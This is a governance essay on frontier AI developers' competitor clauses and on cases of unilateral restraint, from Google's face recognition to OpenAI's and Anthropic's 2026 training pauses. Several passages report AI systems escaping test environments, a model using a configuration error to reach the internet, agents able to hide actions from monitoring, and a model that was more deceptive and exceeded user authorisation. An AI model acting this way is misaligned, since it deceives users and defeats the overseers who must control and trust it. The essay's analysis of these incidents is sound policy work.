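In the April 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update this framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still using that version in September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 version. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to revise the framework but gave no date.

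### Google DeepMind's allowance for other models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no separate clause on competitors, but two passages deal with the same problem. According to one, in the overview, some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, so Google DeepMind's own adoption would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This passage explains why one developer's caution may achieve little, but does not itself permit Google DeepMind to do less.

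Google DeepMind's rules for deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable take rivals into account. For models that people could misuse, the company considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise in this passage to announce that a rival's weak safeguards influenced its decision, or to stay more protective than the rival.

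However, Google DeepMind does not list rivals' weak safeguards among its considerations when it assesses the release of models that could automate AI research. It does allow a comparison with rivals when it judges how well it must protect a model against theft.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, and it was still the latest version on the company's list in late July. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement overall but says it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

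### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic began with a stronger promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its safeguards were inadequate, as quoted by Firstpost. Anthropic now describes this as a promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the promise, because version 2 already let Anthropic consider lowering its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

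Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Even so, GovAI's initial reaction was "rather negative".

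Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4 as of 8 July 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help people with basic training to make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its existing protections whatever others do. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security that could stop even the most powerful states from stealing them. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, which might or might not achieve that level of security.

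Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. Two of the promises below concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if it has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
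| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and careless, which is roughly how cautious employees at Google might have seen OpenAI in December 2022. Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some work in 2026, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so. The promise in the first row lapses when a rival catches up, which is also when Google stopped holding back.

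### The argument for competitor clauses

Anthropic bases its argument on the total risk from all developers. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its view, the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Anthropic dropped its pledge even though it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

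The argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the easiest model to exploit, so a second poorly protected model may add little danger. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether or not a rival's system could do the same. If each careless developer's system has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, two such developers create a 9.75% risk and three create about 14.3%. The third adds about 4.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the first, so the others' carelessness does little to excuse its own. Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this difference between misuse and accidents, but OpenAI's clause applies to AI self-improvement as well as to weapons and cyberattacks.

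The argument also assumes that the company using the clause is the careful one. Several competitors could each sincerely believe this of themselves and relax their safeguards to stay ahead of the rest. Outsiders would need to check how the company used its lead, for example how much of its computing power went into safety research.

A better defence may be that making a conditional promise is more honest. These policies are voluntary, and a company under enough pressure can rewrite an unconditional one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company does not have to publish the new version before the day it takes effect. With its clause, OpenAI at least told the public in advance what it would have to establish before relaxing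 its safeguards.

### Whether the clauses leave anything binding

The blogger thezvi raises the main objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any AI developer's safety commitments worthless. If every company's policy has an exception for careless rivals, each can point to another and none has to hold back.

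Strictly speaking, this goes too far, because if every developer keeps strong safeguards, no clause applies and each company still has to keep its promise. The clauses then work like an agreement in which each developer is careful as long as the others are. They fail when one developer is careless, even if that developer has no policy.

The more rivals a developer has, the more likely it is that at least one will give it an excuse to abandon restraint. Suppose that each rival has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, independently of the others. A developer with three rivals then has a 27% chance of getting an excuse that year. For each of METR's twelve developers, which has eleven rivals, the chance is 69%. The 10% is invented, and few of the twelve build the most capable models, but the calculation shows how a clause that each company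 expects to use rarely could apply in most years.

One exception can also lead to another. Suppose we rate safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. If OpenAI judged that lowering its own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the overall risk, its clause would let it drop to just above 3. A third developer could then cite two weakly protected models instead of one. If the first rival later raised its safeguards to 8, the clause would require OpenAI to raise its own above that level, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

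### Conditions that would limit the damage

Public notice would help most if it came before the developer relaxed its safeguards. Governments and customers could then object, and the rival could show that it had better protections than the developer believed. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly but does not say when. A drawback is that other developers would also learn from the notice that they may have grounds to relax their own safeguards, so the announcement should include the evidence for the decision.

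Outside reviewers could check whether the rival has the dangerous capability and lacks safeguards, since a company that wants to release its own model has a reason to conclude that both are true. Anthropic's existing rules for outside review could be used for this. Its reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. But it requires a review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version, or when the Trust asks for one. Reviewers also have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the company has acted.

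If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible officer can approve it alone. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the exception slower and more embarrassing to use, which might deter a company from using it casually. They would not help much if the directors feared losing the race as much as the managers did.

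A developer could also limit the exception to misuse, where a rival's weak safeguards can make its own matter less, and promise to restore its protections within a set time after the rival improves. It could set a minimum that no competitor's behaviour can lower, as Anthropic does with its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Rivals could then count on that minimum even when they can't see what the company is building.

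## Other developers that held back alone

Google withheld its chatbots for mixed reasons, and the chatbots were not very dangerous. Other developers have held back alone for different reasons, and by 2026 they were doing so with much more capable systems. The questions for each case are what the developer held back, for how long, what its rivals did meanwhile, and how the restraint ended.

### Google's face recognition

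Google withheld a finished technology years before it built LaMDA. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, told a technology conference that Google had built a face recognition system but decided not to release it because people could use it for very bad purposes as well as good ones. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped. Google later used face recognition to group photos in people's own collections, but it did not offer a search engine that could identify strangers by their faces.

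Facebook also built a similar tool and kept it from the public, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2023. Clearview AI, a less cautious start-up, copied billions of photos from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, and developed its matching software from academic papers. The Indiana State Police became its first paying customer in 2019. In January 2020, when Hill revealed what Clearview was doing, the company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service within the past year.

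If Google could have launched such a service in 2011, its restraint and Facebook's delayed the technology by nearly eight years. That estimate is probably too high, since face recognition improved enormously during the 2010s and nobody outside Google can test what it had in 2011.

Google told Clearview to stop collecting images from YouTube but didn't release a competing product, whereas it later released Bard to compete with ChatGPT. So a rival's launch doesn't always end a developer's restraint. The most likely explanation is that Google still had little to lose by waiting. Clearview didn't threaten its search advertising, and a face search under Google's own name would have invited lawsuits and outrage.

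But Google's restraint did not protect people from Clearview, or from PimEyes, a website that lets anyone search for a face. In the United States, a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law did more to protect them, because Clearview settled it in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it would not release the full version yet. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published a paper and a small version with less than a tenth of the parameters, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

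Outsiders could therefore study each version before the next one came out, which Google never allowed with LaMDA. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, so releasing the full model added little danger from credible machine-written text. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text.

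Other people could copy GPT-2 fairly easily. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had replicated it, but decided against publishing his model after talking to OpenAI staff and others. On 22 August, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing. They argued that a release would help researchers prepare for misuse. The public therefore had a copy 189 days into the 264 days that OpenAI held back the full model.

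OpenAI's announcement thus persuaded one replicator to hold back but not the next, and a single release is enough to end the delay. The announcement may even have encouraged copying, since everyone learned from it that the result was impressive and roughly how to get it. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That could mean OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, the staged release had worked, or well-written spam is hard to spot.

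### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022. The company had roughly 50 employees, and a launch could have made it famous. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to continue internal safety testing instead, to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

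Anthropic had no search engine or advertising to protect, so Claude is better evidence than LaMDA of what happens when a developer holds back out of sincere concern about safety. The evidence is still imperfect, because a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users, and Amodei, like Pichai, has an interest in how people remember the delay.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. NDTV reports that Amodei described his reasoning on a podcast: "Okay, the arms race has kicked off. So now we can release our model." Holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race once ChatGPT had started one, so the main reason for waiting was gone, even if Claude's safety had not changed since November.

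Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months and Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. TIME estimates the decision cost the company billions of dollars. It also notes that ChatGPT's launch, the kind of event Amodei had tried not to bring about, had the benefit of alerting regulators to the risks he had worried about for years. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told the magazine. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

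Anthropic's unreleased chatbot may also have hurried OpenAI. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic*, describes rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told staff in November 2022 to launch one within weeks. Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), in *The New York Times*, is less specific about the rival. It reports that OpenAI had planned to wait for GPT-4 early in 2023, but some executives worried that other companies would upstage it with their own chatbots. They also wanted users' feedback on an older model before releasing the new one. ChatGPT came out 13 days after staff received their instructions.

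Both accounts depend largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI might have launched early for the feedback alone. But if the accounts are right, OpenAI rushed to beat a competitor that was deliberately waiting. If OpenAI had known that Anthropic was holding back, and believed it, the public might have gone without such a chatbot for another three months or so, until GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this problem when firms can't see each other's progress. Anthropic kept both its chatbot and its decision to withhold it private, so OpenAI could not respond to that decision.

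A public promise from Anthropic to hold Claude back might not have helped. OpenAI had reasons to distrust such a promise from a company founded by its former staff, and Google and Character.AI had chatbots too. An announcement would also have shown every competitor how good Claude was, much as the GPT-2 paper showed what GPT-2 could do.

### Two short delays in 2025

Some developers hold back too briefly for rivals to take advantage. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were hurrying to launch their own models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the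 team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. Anthropic then released it, but Amodei still called the delay painful.

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy had already set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company had to do if it built such a model, so the staff knew what to test for.

OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025, the second time indefinitely. Sam Altman explained in July that the company needed more safety tests because nobody can recall a model's parameters after publication. The same day, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to a Greek article on Liberal.gr that relays TechCrunch. OpenAI published its own model on 5 August, about three weeks after the date it had missed. The safety tests may have taken those three weeks, so the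 timing does not show that OpenAI hurried because of Kimi K2.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it because the company considered the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses too dangerous for a general release. A group on the chat service Discord still gained access to the model on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic.

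OpenAI caught up within weeks, when its GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's simulated attack. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It then kept two lines of models. When it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, only vetted organisations could use Mythos.

According to a Reuters report quoted by Freedom Bunker, Amodei has claimed that holding back the Mythos models probably cost his company a large part of a lead of several months. GPT-5.5's result makes a several-month lead in cyberattacks look doubtful, although Anthropic may have been further ahead in other skills that AISI did not test.

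This restraint seems easier to sustain than Google's. Google had to release LaMDA or offer nothing, whereas Anthropic could earn money from a public model and keep the most dangerous abilities for selected customers. But dividing access this way helps only while rivals restrict the same abilities.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

All the developers described so far kept training while they withheld a product. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the second half of 2026, after AI systems had broken out of test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers.

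On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company used the time to harden its research systems against escape and to extend its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

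OpenAI had also slowed work on its Astra model earlier that month because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this was the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release Astra. It restarted the largest training run on 28 August and began rolling Astra out on 3 September.

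Rivals did not join in. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public, and added that neither company was stopping. Meta seemed to be doing the opposite, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

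Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing should mean giving a laboratory as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards. On that view, two weeks could be plenty or far too little, and outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had fixed to judge.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws. OpenAI said it restarted on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

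OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in them during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

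A training pause doesn't have to interrupt product launches. This one began on about 20 September, counting back 11 days from 1 October. Two days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Both companies were selling models they had already trained, so customers would notice a training pause only months later, if at all.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. It had planned to release the model in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

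Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 six weeks after OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up an improvement by shelving the new version but stayed in the competition. It also had a selfish reason to wait, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. These faults made the model a worse product as well as an unsafe one, as invented facts had done with LaMDA.

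### Anthropic's delay from November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, which means getting it to behave as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

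Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

Anthropic announced two other limits. It would delay the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Also, when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it internally for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

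The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to investors and competition. The wait delays research by less than two weeks, because the company can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, for example, the company loses about 20% of two weeks' progress, or under three days.

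In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Postponing one model's pretraining is still a pause as the word is used here, but a limited one.

Google kept releasing models, with four Gemini 4 launches between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. In China, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. These launches don't show that anyone took advantage of Anthropic's delay, because they all came before the announcement of 30 November and the companies must have started training the models even earlier. In late October, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market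 listing had disclosed a delay of more than a month, but even that was too late to explain the launches.

OpenAI responded to the essay within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The statement recalls that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but it does not announce a new one. How rivals act will be easier to judge once they have had time to change their training plans.

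### Whether the 2026 pauses cost anything

A costly signal has to require a large sacrifice from a developer that doesn't mean it. Both companies say that they sacrificed a lot by holding back. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because, by his account, the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to 12 months ahead of their Chinese rivals. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead over an American rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese rivals.

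The true loss is smaller if useful work continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't stop its smaller-scale research, and that Amodei conceded in a note to the essay that this would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that speed, even a year with six weeks of no progress would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace.

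Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the time and computing power on the next stage of their training anyway. The launch of two new models on 9 November makes this possible but doesn't prove it. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. A third pointed to the researchers Anthropic had moved to safety work, which is hard to explain as part of a normal schedule. The third commenter also thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount, in which case the delay would do little to weaken Anthropic's position. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, compared with Anthropic's 42, but that excludes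 the longer hold on OpenAI's largest run.

A critic on X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the result as "heroic moral restraint". The prospectus weakens that charge slightly, because the company had told investors about the delay a month before the essay and given security as the reason. But a company might postpone training over security for purely commercial reasons, because it fears the theft of its most valuable model.

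Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because the shares had been listed for less than two weeks and had been falling, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew most of the news.

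OpenAI also benefited from its pauses. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Even for a company that cared only about winning, keeping the others may have been worth losing two weeks of training.

The blogger thezvi neither accepts nor rejects Anthropic's account as a whole. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is compelled by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see. That seems the fairest reading of both companies in 2026. OpenAI in particular could hardly have carried on as before after its models attacked other organisations.

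An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could settle much of this by comparing the training plan from before the decision with what happened. The evaluator could also check whether the computing power reserved for pretraining went to safety work, went to other capability research or went unused. Without such a check, the strongest evidence that the pauses involved a sacrifice is the transfer of staff, because those researchers can't improve capabilities while doing other work.

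### What separates the cases

Developers held back longest when few organisations had the technology and all of them were reluctant to release it. Google and Facebook both held back face search, and years passed before a company with less to lose appeared. By 2022 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Character.AI all had good chatbots, and Claude's head start lasted about three months. Mythos Preview's head start lasted weeks.

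Two graduates could copy GPT-2 for about $50,000, whereas nobody could build a model like Claude Mythos Preview for anything close to that. Yet outsiders took six months to publish a copy of GPT-2, and OpenAI came close to matching Mythos much sooner because it had already been training a comparable model. A high cost doesn't protect a developer's lead if rivals have already spent the money, but it does limit the number of companies whose cooperation a cautious developer needs.

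OpenAI's openness about GPT-2 persuaded Leahy not to release his copy, and Anthropic's silence about Claude may have contributed to OpenAI releasing ChatGPT sooner. But announcing a withheld model also draws attention to it. A developer could attract less attention by announcing its limits on release or training without publishing the model's results, although rivals would then have less reason to believe the developer.

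End conditions may help a developer keep control of the timing. Google had set none for LaMDA and Anthropic had announced none for the first Claude, and both companies released their chatbots within four months of ChatGPT. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the September pause, the developer had specific work to finish and resumed when it judged that work done. This comparison makes end conditions look more effective than they may be, because those two delays lasted only days and rivals had little chance to interfere. Anthropic's hold on general releases will be a harder test, because it depends on better detection of misuse and has no end date, and Google is already selling competing models.

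The table sets these cases beside Google's chatbots, as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Case | What the developer held back | For how long | What rivals did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face recognition | Search that names strangers | From 2011 | Clearview AI sold its own from 2019 | Google kept holding back |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | The full model | 9 months | Outsiders published a copy after 6 months | Full release, November 2019 |
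| Google's chatbots | An open-ended public chatbot | 22 months from LaMDA's announcement | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Google opened Bard 111 days later |
| Anthropic's first Claude | A finished chatbot | Roughly 7 months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Release, March 2023 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Release | About a week | Hurried their own launches | Tests found less danger than feared |
| OpenAI's open model | Publication of the parameters | Roughly 7 weeks, in two delays | Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 | Release, August 2025 |
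| Claude Mythos Preview | General access | 2 months | OpenAI came close within weeks | Public got Fable 5; Mythos models stayed restricted |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic said it had no need to pause | Training resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 | Training resumed after tests and repairs |
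| GPT-6.1 Astra | A launch planned for October 2026 | No end date given | Google and Anthropic launched new models | No later release reported |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks, from November 2026 | Google and Moonshot AI had just launched new models | Decision due in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release | Until misuse detection improves | Too early to tell | Still in force |
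| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model in capability research | 14 days for each model | Too early to tell | Still in force, as an experiment |

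## Whether one developer's restraint can become a norm

A developer that holds back alone would achieve much more if its rivals later did the same. They could copy it without an agreement or law, but they would have to see what it had done and believe that it had given something up. Someone they depend on, such as their staff, their customers or a government, would also have to press them to match it.

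### Costly signals

Any developer can call itself cautious, so rivals need a reason to believe it. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for such reasons in costly signals. It defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. CSET describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that an audience can hold against the sender, such as a promise to test AI models.
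- **Sunk costs** are part of the commitment from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, as with continuing checks on AI systems or on the use of chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

The expense has to deter a bluffer. Suppose that any developer gains *b* if others believe it is cautious. A signal has a net cost of *c*₁ for a sincere developer, which also values the added safety, and *c*₂ for one that only wants to win. The signal tells the two apart if

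*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂.

As an invented example, *b* might be 5, and a long delay might make the sincere developer lose 3 and the bluffer lose 8. Only the sincere developer would then delay, because only its loss is smaller than *b*. But if neither had a product ready, the bluffer might lose just 1, so it would delay too.

CSET applied its framework to two actions by AI companies. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and the tests and safeguards applied to it. Anthropic had held back its first Claude until another company released a similarly capable chatbot. CSET considered the delay a credible signal because Anthropic gave up revenue, which CSET classed as an installment cost, and avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. Helen Toner co-wrote the study while she sat on OpenAI's board.

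A weakness of the example is that Anthropic did not announce the delay at the time, so its restraint could influence only what people believed about the company afterwards.

### Why Google gave rivals nothing to match

Google said publicly that it was holding Meena back over safety and bias, but it said so on its research blog and did not explain what would count as safe enough. When Pichai and Dean defended the company's caution to employees in December 2022, they stressed the risk to its reputation. A start-up with little reputation to lose could accept that reasoning and still launch a chatbot.

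Google's restraint also fails the cost test, since a company that cared only about its search advertising might have waited as well.

Google had already published a standard, its AI Principles of 2018. According to Meena's former product manager, Google's leaders cited the principles when they refused to release the chatbot, so the principles did restrain people inside the company. CSET lists public policy statements among its examples of tying hands, but a promise ties a company's hands only if outsiders can tell when the company breaks it. Google could make the same claim, "built and tested for safety," about LaMDA while withholding it and about Bard on the day it opened.

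Google came closer to a usable standard in the LaMDA paper, which compared the model's safety and accuracy with those of people. But Google never promised to wait until LaMDA matched people on both. If it had, journalists and customers could have asked OpenAI how ChatGPT scored.

Anthropic gave rivals much more information when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic also set up Project Glasswing, which gave chosen partners access so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

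Even so, people disagreed about what the restriction meant. Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reports a technology insider's view that Anthropic's warnings are a way to create hype and corner the market. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had already described both problems with such signals. A company may be able to fake them, and the same signal can mean different things to different audiences.

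### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic's strategy depends on other companies copying it. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic would show that a responsible practice is possible, and competition would then push other companies to adopt it. He says the phrase does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Other companies could use the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk would help outsiders oversee the industry.

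Much of the pressure on other companies comes from recruitment. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. He names no company or practice in this account, so outsiders can't check how often this happens.

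thezvi likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may cite X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies would then overestimate how much X matters to the people they hope to hire.

A race to the top is in tension with costly signaling. A costly signal is convincing because sending it would hurt a company that doesn't mean it, whereas practices spread in a race to the top because they benefit the companies that adopt them. If a safety practice attracts good engineers, even a company that cares nothing for safety has a reason to adopt it. That could still make AI safer, but it would be weak evidence of the company's intentions.

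Some critics think Anthropic's caution already helps it commercially. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). If they are right, rivals would still have a commercial reason to copy Anthropic, but mainly in the things that customers and recruits can see.

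### What other developers have copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By February 2024 OpenAI had its own Preparedness Framework, which it described to an American standards agency in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). Google DeepMind and others followed, and METR has since counted twelve such policies.

The companies copied the general form more than the contents. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk areas. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

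The timing is consistent with other developers imitating Anthropic, but governments were also asking for safeguards. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that 16 companies had agreed to the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments by the summer of 2024. Some developers might have written policies even if Anthropic had never published one.

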